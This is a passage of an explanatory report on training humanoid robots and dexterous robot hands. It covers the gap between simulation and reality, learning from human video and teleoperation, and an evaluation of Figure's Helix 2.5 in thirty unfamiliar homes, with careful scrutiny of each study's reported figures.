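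Simulation can still be useful when a humanoid has to use its hands. *Zero-HLM* (2026) compares two ways of training a humanoid to walk to a table and move objects. A model trained on simulated examples completed 43.3 percent of the real tasks, against 46.7 percent for one trained on the same number of real examples. Both models failed more than half the time, which suggests that handling objects involves difficulties that more accurate simulated physics alone wouldn't remove.

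### A language model at the controls

A general-purpose language model can also direct a trained walking policy. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested this with a simulated G1 that had 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each language model worked as a coding agent, writing and running programs to control the robot. For each task, it had five practice episodes and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

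The ten tasks were:

- playing a melody on a toy piano
- giving checkmate in one move
- adding a number on an abacus
- carrying a box to a shelf
- putting a dish in a dishwasher
- loading a washing machine
- fitting a part onto a cart
- pouring water through a coffee dripper
- watering plants
- walking to a goal without disturbing a package

The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 43. Every model completed the walking task every time. Astra also succeeded in every episode of the piano, abacus and cart tasks, but in only 21 of 60 episodes on the other six tasks. Across all the models, five dishes reached the rack in 90 attempts, and no model got any laundry into the machine. The results don't divide simply into success at walking and failure at handling, because Astra could fit a part onto a cart, which involves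 careful contact.

The perfect walking scores are probably due in large part to a trained controller underneath the language model. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) found that none of the models tested could get a simulated G1 to stand up from the floor by controlling its joints, even when the simulator paused to wait for the model's output. Controlling the robot in real time would take about 83 commands a second, and the models produced fewer than one. They did much better on legged robots when they could give simple directions to a trained policy.

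The Artificial Analysis test runs entirely in simulation, so it measures how well the models plan and write code, but not how well their programs work on a real robot. *HuGo* (2026) measured performance on a real G1 in two tasks that required it to walk and move objects. Language models wrote the control code, a trained policy moved the joints, and motion-capture cameras tracked the scene. The best programs succeeded in 14 of 15 trials on one task and 10 of 15 on the other, close to their simulated scores. Some others did worse on the real robot than in simulation, even though the researchers had picked the programs with the highest simulated scores.

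A similar arrangement has worked in a real kitchen. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) connected GPT Astra to a G1 with ready-made skills for navigating, picking things up and opening drawers. The robot gathered coffee bags and threw away old cartons, though it had never seen the kitchen before. The developers chose these demonstrations, so the results show that the method can work but not how often.

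### What dancing and running show

The most popular videos of humanoids show the skills that transfer best from simulation to real robots. At the 2025 Spring Festival Gala in China, according to Understanding AI, Unitree's robots walked stiffly and waved handkerchiefs. A year later, they did backflips. The fastest robot time over 100 metres fell from more than 20 seconds in 2025 to 8.86 seconds in 2026. These are real advances in motors and balance, and the gala robots performed without teleoperation.

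But a dancing robot follows a routine set in advance, on a flat stage, and carries little or nothing. As Brian Machado, who runs the robotics company Bracket Bot, told the newsletter, "the floor doesn't do anything." A drinks can moves when a robot touches it, and Karol Hausman of Physical Intelligence said that picking one up can be very difficult. Figure, which competes with Unitree, says most acrobatic robots replay pre-planned motions and can't adapt if an object shifts. A short performance also doesn't test endurance, and overheating limits how long the G1 can run.

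Theophile Gervet, president of the robotics startup Genesis AI, says manipulation accounts for more than 90 percent of the value of robotics. His company works on manipulation, so he has an interest in making this claim, but a robot that can only walk can do few jobs.

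## Experiments on hands trained in simulation

Policies trained in simulation can also control real robot hands. In one recent study, moving from simulation to real hands reduced their success rate about as much as the same move does for a good walking policy. But the hands handled only a few rigid objects, most of which had been used in training, whereas legged robots have crossed ground unlike anything in their simulators. Unfamiliar objects may be a bigger problem for hands than the move to a real robot.

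### OpenAI's robot hand

The best-known early attempt was OpenAI's, described in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018). It used the Shadow Dexterous Hand, which has five fingers and 24 degrees of freedom. The hand had to turn a block lying in its palm to match a series of target orientations. A run ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one target or reached 50 targets in a row.

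The simulator modeled the hand only roughly. It turned the joints directly, while tendons move the real ones, and its fingertips were rigid. The researchers made up for this with domain randomization. They varied the block's size by 5 percent, friction by 30 percent and masses by 50 percent, and added delays, play in the gears and small random pushes. They did not use the hand's touch sensors because the readings were too hard to simulate. After the policy had handled a block for five seconds, the contents of its memory showed in 80 percent of cases whether the block was larger or smaller than average.

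Learning to turn the block took about three years of simulated practice when the physics stayed fixed, and about 100 years when it varied. On the real hand, the policy trained with varied physics reached a median of 13 targets in a row, compared with zero for the policy trained with fixed physics. The policy trained with varied physics still did worse on the real hand than in simulation, where its median was 50, the maximum. Its ten real runs ranged from one target to 50. An eight-sided prism was harder, with a median of 30 in simulation and five in reality, and the hand never managed more than a few turns in a row with a ball. Some runs failed because an edge caught in a screw hole that the simulator left out.

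A year later, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, moved on to a much harder object. They used a method they called automatic domain randomization, in which the training program began with a single version of the simulated physics and widened the range of variation as the policy improved. Training ran for months and gave the policy about 13,000 years of simulated practice. An existing program worked out which faces to turn, so the policy only had to turn them.

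In ten trials, the hand completed at least half of a full scramble six times and all of it twice. A full scramble took 43 moves, including flips of the whole cube. A 20 percent chance of completing 43 moves means each move worked about 96 percent of the time. Completing nine scrambles in ten would require 99.8 percent. The hand used sensors inside the cube that measured the angle of each face. With cameras alone, it got halfway twice and never finished.

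Akkaya and colleagues also repeated the block test. One policy, trained with ranges that people had chosen, averaged 42.5 targets in simulation and 2.7 on the real hand. Another, trained for just as long with automatic ranges, had a similar average in simulation, 40.5, but reached about five times as many targets on the real hand, 13.3. The policy trained longest averaged 46.7 in simulation and 32.0 on the real hand. The researchers also reran the original 2018 policy after modifying the hand and its simulator. Its average on the real hand fell from 18.8 to 4.0, so a policy that works on one hand may do much worse after even a modest change to the hardware.

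OpenAI acknowledged that solving the cube this way was "still not easy", and by 2021 it had disbanded its robotics team. Other laboratories kept using the method.

### Four sources of error in one grasp

*Closing the Reality Gap* sorts the differences between simulated and real hands into four groups: sensing, motors, contact physics and unfamiliar states. All four can affect a task as ordinary as picking up a paper cup of coffee.

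The simulator has the cup's exact position, but a real robot has to estimate it from camera images. The vision system for the Rubik's cube misjudged the cube's position by an average of 2.6 millimetres in simulated images and 6.5 millimetres in real ones. If the fingers close at 10 centimetres per second, an error of 6.5 millimetres makes one finger touch the cup 65 milliseconds early and start to push it over.

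The motors then add errors of their own. With two degrees of play in its lowest joint, a nine-centimetre finger can end up 3 millimetres from where the policy sent it. A motor also gets weaker as it speeds up. The greatest torque it can produce is roughly

$$\tau_{\max} = \tau_0\left(1 - \frac{|\omega|}{\omega_{\max}}\right)$$

where $\tau_0$ is its torque at a standstill, $\omega$ is its speed and $\omega_{\max}$ is its top speed. At half its top speed, the finger has only half its strength. A simulator that leaves this out will teach the policy to close the hand faster than the real hand can.

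Once the fingers touch the cup, the contact physics also differs from the simulation. The simulated cup is probably rigid, with the same friction all over. Real paper bends, so closing the fingers another millimetre adds less force than it did in training, and a damp patch can make one finger slip while the others hold.

By now the cup may be tilted, with one finger under the rim. The policy may never have practised from that position, so its next command is more likely to be wrong, and a wrong command can lead to an even less familiar position. A booster's landing software can usually correct a small error before it grows.

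*Closing the Reality Gap* addresses the first three sources directly. To simulate touch quickly, it places 120 virtual sensors on each fingertip and calculates how far each one has sunk into the object. The force on a sensor is roughly proportional to that depth. The program then reduces the 120 readings to a total force and the point where it acts, both of which the real fingertip can also measure.

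The real hand has no torque sensors, so the researchers estimated torque from motor current. They pressed on each fingertip with a range of forces and found that current in the real hand and torque in the simulated one both rose in proportion to the force. They then scaled both from 0 to 1. If the largest current in the test was 0.8 amperes, for example, a reading of 0.4 amperes enters the policy as 0.5, which in training represented half the largest torque. They also simulated the play in the motors' gears and the motors' loss of strength at speed, and varied both.

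The researchers also found that policies trained with objects on a table learned to exploit the simulation's unrealistic friction, using precarious two-finger pinches that failed on the real hand. So they turned the simulated hand palm up and dropped objects into it, which encouraged grips that wrap around the object.

In ten real trials, the hand turned a cube by 90 degrees an average of 25 times before failing. Without any touch information, the average was 1.1. The cube contained a sensor that measured its orientation, and without that sensor the average was 11. The researchers did not publish matching success rates from simulation, so the study shows that the policy transferred to the real hand but not how much worse it performed there.

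A shorter paper, also called *Closing the Reality Gap*, has the same tables of results as the longer version, down to the length of every run, so it is not a separate confirmation. The two papers also use the same hand and have two authors in common. The longer version came from ByteDance in December 2025, and the shorter one from universities in Beijing and London.

### Gaps measured in 2026

Zeng, Ding and colleagues (2026) measure the gap most directly in *DexSim2Real*. They used a four-fingered Allegro hand with touch sensors, mounted on a robot arm, and report 150 real trials of each of six tasks, judged by people who didn't know which method they were watching. In the new method, an AI model compares simulated images with photographs of the real robot and rates the simulated images' realism from 1 to 10. A search program adjusts the simulator to raise that score while keeping some variety.

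| Task | Plain randomization, simulated | Plain, real | New method, simulated | New method, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up and placing an object | 93.2% | 71.5% | 96.8% | 92.3% |
| Stacking two blocks | 88.5% | 58.3% | 93.1% | 85.7% |
| Fitting a peg into a hole | 79.4% | 45.2% | 87.5% | 78.4% |
| Turning a cube in the hand | 65.3% | 32.1% | 81.4% | 71.2% |
| Flipping an object with a spatula | 57.8% | 28.4% | 77.2% | 67.8% |
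| Pouring grains | 58.1% | 35.7% | 82.1% | 73.5% |

The average gap is 28.5 percentage points for plain randomization and 8.2 for the new method, though the paper gives the second figure as 8.3. A third method, active domain randomization, has a gap of 19.2 points. It learns which variations are most useful to practise on. It is different from OpenAI's automatic method, although both are abbreviated ADR.

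All the simulation-trained methods had the same simulator and training budget, so this is a better comparison than one between laboratories. However, the new method's reported success rate of 92.3 percent is impossible in 150 trials, because 138 successes would be 92.0 percent and 139 would be 92.7. None of its other real-world success rates matches a whole number of successes either. Perhaps Zeng and colleagues scored the trials in a way they don't describe. They also report that the new method brought the simulator's friction much closer to measured values, which is surprising because a picture contains little evidence of friction. The large difference between methods may well be real, but other laboratories need to replicate it.

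Hong and Zhang (2026), in *Learning Object-Centric Motion Priors from Human for Robotic Dexterous Manipulation*, found gaps of a similar size with a different method. They trained a network to predict how a hand and an object would move next, using recordings of people handling objects. They then trained a policy in simulation, rewarding it for following the predictions. They used system identification to match the simulated motors to the real ones, and ran each test 20 times on real hardware.

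The success rate for grasping and lifting objects averaged 84 percent in simulation and 77 percent in reality. For grasping around an obstacle, the rates were 66 and 63 percent. For moving the hinged part of an object such as a laptop or a box, the rates were 66 and 53 percent.

*Learning Visual-Tactile Dexterous Manipulation From Human Videos with Simulated Interaction* (Chen, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) describes Dex-X, a system that rebuilds videos of human hands in a simulator, which supplies the contact forces that a video can't record. A "teacher" policy learns each task in the simulator with information that no real robot would have, such as details about the object's shape and contacts. A "student" policy then learns to imitate the teacher using only a depth camera, joint sensors and touch.

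The student controlled a real Sharpa hand, whose maker took part in the study. In 30 trials of each task, it picked up a cube 28 times, poured from a cup 24 times, lifted a cup 22 times and cleaned a table with a squeegee 16 times. In most of the failed squeegee trials, it did not get a grip on the tool, or it dropped the tool or hit something afterwards.

The study also reports 65.9 percent success in simulation, but that is the teacher's average over a different set of tasks, so comparing it with the real results would not measure the sim-to-real gap. The real wrist was 1.1 centimetres from its simulated path while approaching the cube, 2.7 while grasping it and 3.8 while lifting it. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to the real arm giving way under load. The hand usually picked up the cube anyway, so feedback could compensate for an error of that size.

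Touch sensing helped in all three studies that tested it. Dex-X picked up the cube in 11 of 30 attempts without touch, compared with 14 without its camera. In DexSim2Real, removing touch lowered performance by 8 points on average and by 14 when turning a cube in the hand. Policies can therefore learn to use touch from simulation, even though the simulated sensors are crude. The touch sensors on newer robot hands may be more useful than the shortage of touch recordings suggests.

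### What a gap leaves out

A policy can have a small gap between simulation and reality because it performs poorly in both, so the gap has to be read alongside the real success rate. Hong and Zhang also tested an earlier method, ManipTrans, which averaged 31 percent success at grasping in simulation and 32 percent in reality. On the obstacle task it scored zero in both, so it had no gap.

The length of the task also affects how large the gap between simulation and reality looks. If every turn of the block had the same chance of success, the average runs in OpenAI's 2018 experiments correspond to about 99.4 percent per turn in simulation and 95.4 percent in reality. That gap is only 4 points, though the results of 50 targets in simulation and 13 in reality look much worse than anything from 2026. Losses also compound when short tasks are combined. If each step had the average success rates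 in DexSim2Real, a robot that could not retry would complete a ten-step chore 23 percent of the time in simulation and 9 percent in reality.

The studies also differ in how they chose objects and what they counted as failure:

| Study | Objects in the real tests | Real trials per test | Rule for failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrychowicz and colleagues | A block and a prism, both used in training | 10 | One drop ends the run |
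| *Closing the Reality Gap*, cube turning | One cube, also used in training | 10 | The run continues until the hand fails |
| Zeng and colleagues | Training objects, plus 10 new ones on two tasks | 150 | The hand may try again within 30 seconds |
| Hong and Zhang | Five familiar and five new for grasping, three and three for hinges | 20 | No lift of 10 centimetres, or no turn of 30 degrees |
| Chen and colleagues | Training objects, plus four new ones for picking up | 30 | The hand doesn't complete the task |

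Letting the hand try again is reasonable, since people do it too, but it hides drops that would matter with a full glass. The small numbers of trials are a bigger weakness. In a test of 20 trials, a 5-point difference in success rate amounts to one trial. Hong and Zhang's robot succeeded in 17 of 20, so its true success rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 64 to 95 percent.

A "new" object also means different things in different studies. In Hong and Zhang's study, the object was missing from the data used to train the motion predictor, but the policy itself appears to have trained with a simulated copy. Dex-X's test was harder because its policy went straight from the training cube to other objects. It picked up a thinner block in 23 of 30 attempts, but a square one in only eight, and two toy ducks in eight and seven.

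### Is the gap closing?

These results could mean that the gap is closing. On OpenAI's block task, the median on the real hand rose from 13 to 42 between the 2018 and 2019 papers. DexSim2Real cut the gap by more than two thirds without changing the robot. Training also needs far less hardware than it did. The Rubik's cube policy needed 920 computers and 64 graphics processors for months, while Hong and Zhang trained their policy on one graphics card.

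The other interpretation is that the gap is small only on narrow tasks. These experiments all took place in laboratories, and almost all the objects were rigid. Even in DexSim2Real, the gap was 4.5 points for picking up an object and 10.2 for turning a cube in the hand, where the contacts change constantly. Zeng and colleagues say that simulators would need new capabilities to handle cloth-like objects and liquids.

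The gap between simulation and reality isn't clearly different for hands and legs. The better walking policy in *Hiking in the Wild* lost about 7 points on the real robot, close to the average loss in DexSim2Real, and the other lost about 43. Legs do seem to handle unfamiliar conditions better. ANYmal crossed unfamiliar mud and snow, while Dex-X failed most of the time with a toy duck. But DexSim2Real is evidence against a sharp difference, since its success at picking up objects fell only from 92 to 85 percent when the objects were new.

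A robot may also fail with a new object for reasons unrelated to the simulator's accuracy. Hong and Zhang tested new objects both in simulation and in reality, so the effect of new objects can be separated from the effect of moving to a real robot. Their robot succeeded in 79 percent of simulated trials with familiar hinged objects. With new everyday ones, it succeeded in 53 percent of simulated trials and 35 percent of real ones. Of the 44 points lost, 26 came from new objects and 18 from the move to reality. For grasping, 4 points came from new objects and 6 from the move to reality. The samples are small, but they suggest that better simulated physics would fix only part of the problem.

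A larger version of this test could decide between the two readings. After training had finished, someone outside the laboratory would choose perhaps 100 household objects, including soft ones. The researchers would scan them into the simulator and run the same policy from the same starting positions in simulation and on the real hand, without adjusting anything and counting every drop. They would report the results separately for familiar and new objects, and for simple grasps and tasks that involve sliding, squeezing or inserting.

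Measuring a real-world success rate near 78 percent to within 4 points takes about 400 trials. At one minute per trial, each group of objects would need about seven hours of robot time. A laboratory could manage that, though broken robot fingers would slow the testing.

If the gap stayed near 8 points for new objects and difficult contacts, that would support the view that it is closing. If it grew sharply, simulators would still be missing important physics, and hands might need a better contact model or more practice in the real world. If the policy failed on new objects equally often in simulation and in reality, the simulator would be accurate enough, and the remedy would be to practise with many more objects, which mostly takes money and computing power.

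## Experiments with human and real-robot data

A robot can also learn to handle objects from recordings of real work, without a simulator. Some recordings come from teleoperated robots, which store their camera images, joint positions and motor commands. Others are videos of people using their hands. These videos cost much less to collect but contain no motor commands.

In the most informative test of this approach, in September 2026, Figure put its humanoids in 30 homes they had never entered, where they completed 56 percent of their chores. Without first training on recordings of people, the same model completed 8 percent. This is good evidence that such recordings help robots work in unfamiliar homes, but weaker evidence about delicate work, because the chores involved toys, towels and bedding, which are hard to break.

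### From images to movements

In imitation learning, a training program adjusts a neural network until its output is close to what a person did in the same situation. The simplest version looks for the policy $\pi$ that makes this error as small as possible:

$$\min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \pi(o) - \mathbf a \rVert^2\right]$$

Here $o$ is what the robot sensed and $\mathbf a$ is the recorded movement. This method works badly when there are several good ways to move. If half the recordings pass a cup on the left and half pass it on the right, the policy with the smallest error goes down the middle and hits the cup. As with training in simulation, small mistakes can also build up once the robot reaches a position that no recording covers.

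A vision-language-action model is a neural network that takes images and instructions and outputs robot movements. Most of these models start as a vision-language model, which has learned from web data to describe pictures and answer questions about them, so the robot can recognize a pillow before it has moved one. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* describes one such model, π0.7, which combines a Google language model of four billion parameters with a part of 860 million parameters that produces the movements.

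An earlier model from the same company, π0.5, splits its work into two steps:

$$\pi(\mathbf a, \hat\ell \mid o, \ell) = \pi(\hat\ell \mid o, \ell)\;\pi(\mathbf a \mid o, \hat\ell)$$

The instruction $\ell$ might be "clean the bedroom". The model uses this instruction and the camera images to produce a smaller step $\hat\ell$ in words, such as "pick up the pillow". It then turns that step into $\mathbf a$, about one second of movement, and processes new camera images.

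To avoid steering into the cup, the model doesn't calculate the movement in one go. It starts from random numbers and corrects them over several rounds. During training, the program mixes a recorded movement with random noise $\boldsymbol\omega$,

$$\mathbf a_\tau = \tau\,\mathbf a + (1-\tau)\,\boldsymbol\omega$$

where $\tau$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the recorded movement). The network learns to predict $\mathbf a - \boldsymbol\omega$, the direction from the noise to the recording. Different noise leads to different movements, so the robot sometimes passes the cup on the left and sometimes on the right.

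A large network is too slow to react to a slipping object, so Figure's *Helix*, which introduced the first version of the company's model, separated slow scene-reading from fast movement. Helix 02 keeps this separation.

### Earlier tests in unseen homes

Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) argues that the biggest challenge in robotics is doing even a simple task correctly in a new place, rather than agility or dexterity. The company trained π0.5 on only about 400 hours of recordings from wheeled, two-armed robots in real homes, along with data from other kinds of robot, spoken instructions from supervisors, and pictures and captions from the web. More than 97 percent of the examples in the first stage of training did not show a wheeled robot doing housework.

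The robots then cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in three homes that were not in the training data. In a separate experiment, the company varied the number of homes in the training data. When trained on data from about 100 homes, π0.5 did nearly as well in a new home as a model that had trained there. This suggested that unfamiliar homes were a smaller obstacle than many roboticists feared, though the company gave partial credit for unfinished tasks, and the robots had wheels and simple grippers.

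Robots trained only by imitation tend to be slow and unreliable, so in November 2025 Physical Intelligence followed π0.5 with π\*0.6, which also learns from practice on the real robot. With π0.7 (2026), the company tried to get the same skill from a single general model. It says π0.7 matches the speed and robustness of the specialized π\*0.6 models without separate training for each task, and shows "initial signs" of combining skills to do new tasks.

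The company's best-known example is a sweet potato that π0.7 cooked in an air fryer. Live in the Future reports that the training data contained only two recordings involving an air fryer, neither of which showed cooking. In one, a different robot pushed the fryer closed, and in the other, a robot put a plastic bottle inside. The task itself was new, which is harder than working in a new kitchen, but this is a single example that the company chose.

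Physical Intelligence also studied whether its models could learn from videos of people. One method is to track a person's hands and treat them as the robot's grippers. The company found that the videos helped only once the model had trained on plenty of varied robot data. With that training, the model represented human and robot movements in overlapping rather than completely separate ways, and the robot did better on new tasks.

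### Thirty rented homes

Figure did the opposite with Helix 2.5. It started with random weights, trained the model solely on human recordings from a dataset called Index, and then trained it on data for particular chores. The older Helix 02 started from an existing vision-language model, and its chore data came from the places where it would work.

The company rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to its chief executive, Adcock (2026), whose announcement included about four hours of video. It ran 140 trials of each of three chores. *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (박정환, 2026), a post on a Korean machine-learning forum, reproduces the rules and the counts.

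| Chore | What counted as success | Time limit | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying toys | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 1 minute per toy | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Folding towels | All four towels folded and in the basket | 3 minutes per towel | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Making a bed | Duvet flat, with both pillows and both duvet corners at the head of the bed | 1 minute per pillow and per side of the duvet | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
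| All three | | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure's own text gives 9 percent for the model without Index, but 35 successes in 420 trials is 8.3 percent.

A trial failed if the robot left any part of the chore undone or a person had to step in for safety. For example, a trial failed if the robot folded a towel but didn't put it in the basket. Before each trial, people scattered the toys, dropped the towels without smoothing them and messed up the bedding. The robots used each home's own sofas, beds and tables.

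Figure collected no data in the 30 homes. It also kept the test toys, towels and bedding out of its chore data, using an AI model to look for overlaps and people to check the result. For each chore, it used one fixed version of the robot's model, which it did not choose based on test performance.

The homes and objects were new to the model, but Figure had already trained it on each chore in other places. Figure used separate versions for tidying, folding and making the bed, and none could do all three. If the results for each chore were independent, a robot asked to do all three would finish them all about 17 percent of the time.

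The all-or-nothing rule also makes the robot look less capable than it would if each object were scored separately. With 14 toys, a 40 percent success rate corresponds to picking up each toy about 94 percent of the time. The equivalent for towels is 89 percent. To tidy the whole room nine times out of ten, the robot would have to succeed with more than 99 percent of the toys.

Some of the successes came after mistakes. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes a video in which the robot missed the last toy, changed its angle and tried again. It also stepped back when it was badly placed, and walked round the bed to reach the other side. Folding four towels took it more than five minutes.

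### How much of the gain came from Index

The two models had the same design, training settings and chore data, and differed only in whether they had first trained on Index. According to 智东西, the testing was blind. The jump from 8 to 56 percent is too large to be chance, so training on recordings of people must have caused most of it.

But the comparison model had no earlier training. Developers normally start from a vision-language model already trained on web data, as Figure did with Helix 02, and such a model might have scored well above 8 percent on the same chore data. The test therefore shows that Index is much better than no earlier training, but not how much better it is than the usual training on web data.

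腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* reports that none of the three chores made up more than 1.9 percent of Index, so they did not dominate the training data. But even a small share of a dataset this large can contain many hours of examples. People upload about 35 minutes of recordings every second, so if 1 percent of that were bed-making, a single day's uploads would contain about 500 hours of it.

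Figure also compared Helix 2.5 with a version of Helix 02 trained on data from the place where it was tested. Helix 2.5 succeeded about as often with half as much chore data. If that comparison is fair, the unfamiliar homes may not be the main reason for the failures, since the older model failed about as often even with data from the test location. The robot may not be very reliable at these chores yet.

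### The claimed scaling law

Figure believes more recordings will fix this. It trained four models on one, two, four and eight times as much Index data, keeping the model size and the chore data the same. It measured how well each model predicted the next movement in recordings left out of its training. The error fell each time the Index data doubled.

A relationship like this is called a scaling law. Language models follow one that usually has the form

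$$L(D) = L_\infty + A\,D^{-\alpha}$$

where $D$ is the amount of data, $L$ is the prediction error, and $L_\infty$ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. Figure used its three smaller models to forecast the error of the largest. The forecast was off by only 0.54 percent of the total improvement between the smallest and largest models.

The forecast is impressive, but it covers only three doublings. Three models are just enough to determine the three unknowns in the curve above, so only the fourth model tested it. Figure calls this the first scaling law for transfer from people to humanoids, though the startup Generalist had reported similar curves for its own robots in 2025, according to 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026).

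The bigger problem is that the law describes prediction error, not how often the robot finishes a chore. Most of a chore consists of easy movements, such as carrying a towel through the air. A model could get better at predicting those and still miss the corner of the towel, so its average error would fall but its success rate wouldn't rise. Success could also improve faster than error falls, because a small improvement with each toy makes a large difference over 14 toys. Success rates for all four models would help show how the two are related.

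If success rose steadily with data, money would solve much of the remaining problem. Figure is acting as if it will, and has committed an initial $3.5 billion to computing power. Fox (2026) says in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* that this could grow to more than $6 billion.

### What a company's own test can show

Unlike most robot companies, Figure published its failures as well as its successes. The test shows that a humanoid can do these chores in homes it has never seen. 极客公园 reports at least one success in every home.

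The exact rate of 56 percent is less certain. Treating every trial as independent gives a plausible range of 52 to 61 percent, but the real range is wider because there were about 14 trials per home, and trials in the same home share a floor, a bed and lighting. Figure also picked the homes and the chores. The writer at 极客公园 thought the homes still looked like 30 well-lit show flats. A lived-in house with a dog, a toddler and clothes on the floor could be much harder.

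These choices matter less for the comparison between the two models, because both were tested in the same homes. A company could tilt that comparison too, by choosing chores that Index covers well. Nobody outside Figure can rerun the test, and a company recently valued at $39 billion has good reasons to want a large number. The best remedy would be for an outsider to choose the homes and chores after Figure had finalized the model.

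Two competitors criticized the results for different reasons. Tony Zhao, who runs the home-robot company Sunday, replied that useful work requires reliability as well as generalization, and pointed to the 183 failures. Sunday had reported folding 778 of 785 pieces of clothing, or 99.1 percent. Figure's robot had to fold four towels to pass, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. At Sunday's rate, though, a robot would fold four items in a row about 96 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for Figure's robot. Differences in the robots and test locations may explain some of that gap.

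Nikolai Ensslen, who is developing his own humanoid systems, went further and argued that Figure's numbers prove imitation learning does not generalize at all. By "generalize" he means succeed every time in a new place. This is a strange standard, because a robot that fails 40 percent of the time in its own laboratory would fail it without being tried anywhere new. Zhao's objection is stronger. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, notes that Figure itself says it has not solved general humanoid robotics.

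### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubts that robots can catch up through data alone. He estimates that they are 100,000 years behind language models, which is roughly how long a person would take to read the text that trains one. The number is easy to reproduce. A large training set might hold 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, which is about 11 trillion words. At 240 words a minute, day and night, reading them takes

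$$\frac{11 \times 10^{12}}{240 \times 60 \times 8{,}766} \approx 87{,}000 \text{ years}$$

where 8,766 is the number of hours in a year.

Teleoperation can't fill a data gap this large. A robot that records for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 400,000 years to collect 100,000 years of data. Even 10,000 robots, each with an operator, would take about 44 years.

Recordings of people accumulate much faster. Figure's *Introducing Index* reports that people in 108 countries had downloaded the company's app 264,000 times and uploaded more than 16 million videos in four months, and that Figure had paid them $15 million. The app was processing 30 minutes of video every second, or 4.9 years of video a day. In October, Fox reported 35 minutes a second from more than 90,000 people a week, or nearly six years a day. At that rate, Index would take about 48 years to collect 100,000 years of video.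 Figure says it is on a path to 100 times its original volume, which would shorten this to about seven months.

Figure can use less data than it collects, because its software discards poor recordings and any that are too similar to ones it already has, and people check for contributors who are trying to cheat. Every 1,000 hours of the remaining data include 373 different tasks, 1,146 objects and 116 places.

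An hour of video contains far more information than the text a person can read in an hour, but much of it is useless to a robot. Language models train on text, which is also what they have to produce, whereas video doesn't contain the movements a robot has to produce. Nobody knows how much data a robot needs. Physical Intelligence's robot learned to turn a sock inside out from about eight hours of examples, but it built on a large pretrained model, and household work involves many more tasks.

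Goldberg wants companies to make robots useful now, without waiting for the data, by using what he calls good old-fashioned engineering, meaning geometry, physics and conventional control. Those robots would record data while they work, and engineers could use it to replace the weaker parts of the system with learned ones. He points to Waymo's cars and to the parcel-sorting robots of Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded.

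This plan fits the evidence on handling objects fairly well. A learned model could recognize an unfamiliar mug and decide where to hold it, while an ordinary control program keeps the grip force steady and tightens it when the mug slips. The plan is also closer to how rocket engineers work, since they rely on known physics and use feedback for the rest. Its weakness is that it needs a first product good enough to sell, and that product collects data only on its own task. A sorting robot, for example, records many parcels but collects no data on making beds.

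NEO, a home robot from 1X, is a test of a similar idea. According to Salvador, it will arrive with basic abilities, and owners can book a remote human expert for more complicated tasks. If 1X can train on those sessions, its customers will pay for some of its training data.

### What video leaves out

Brooks objects to the type of data used in this kind of training, not the amount. He argues that people depend on touch for dexterity and that videos of people don't record it. He cites an experiment in which a person took a match from a box and lit it in a few seconds. The same person took about four times as long after an anaesthetic numbed their fingertips, even though they could still see clearly and already knew how to light a match.

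Physics explains part of what is missing. For an object between two fingers,

$$\mathbf F_1 + \mathbf F_2 + m\mathbf g = m\ddot{\mathbf r}$$

where $\mathbf F_1$ and $\mathbf F_2$ are the forces from the fingers, $m$ is the object's mass and $\ddot{\mathbf r}$ is its acceleration. A good video shows the acceleration, and from that a model can estimate the total force. But the two fingers squeeze in opposite directions, so their inward forces cancel. The object moves in exactly the same way whether each finger presses with 3.5 newtons or 7. In the earlier pinch-grip example, one of these holds the object and the other crushes it.

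Video can still show force when an object changes shape, as when a sponge flattens or a towel pulls tight. A stiff object such as a glass hardly deforms, so video shows almost nothing about the force on it until it breaks.

Brooks adds that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text partly because engineers had already found good ways to represent that data. For example, they had spent decades working out which parts of a sound matter to a listener. Touch has no comparable tradition, so recording more touch data may not be enough.

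One reply from robot companies is to put touch sensors on the robot and let it learn about force from its own work. Figure's *Scaling Helix* describes feeding the forces the robot applied to packages back into the model, and the fingertips of Figure 03 can detect a force of three grams, about a fiftieth of the weight each finger carried in the pinch-grip example. Figure says that with these sensors and cameras in its palms, the robot has picked out single pills and pushed exact volumes from a syringe, which are the sort of tasks Brooks has in mind. But Figure added the cameras and sensors together, so we can't tell from the demonstrations which of them mattered, and the demonstrations come without success rates.

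Another reply is to have people wear instrumented gloves while they do their chores. Sacra's *Figure's Home-Data Strategy* reports that Sunday has put its Skill Capture Gloves in more than 500 households. A glove can measure finger positions better than a camera, and one with pressure sensors can also record force. But gloves cost more than a phone app, and 500 households is far fewer than the 90,000 people who contribute to Index each week. Gloves also dull the wearer's sense of touch.

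A robot may also not need touch for everything it learns from people. Robots in Figure's earlier *Project Go-Big* programme learned to walk through cluttered rooms after training only on video from a person's point of view. Walking round furniture requires no grip, and much of housework likewise depends on knowing what belongs where, which side of the bed to stand on and what to do next. A robot could learn those things from video, and learn how hard to squeeze from a much smaller set of its own recordings.

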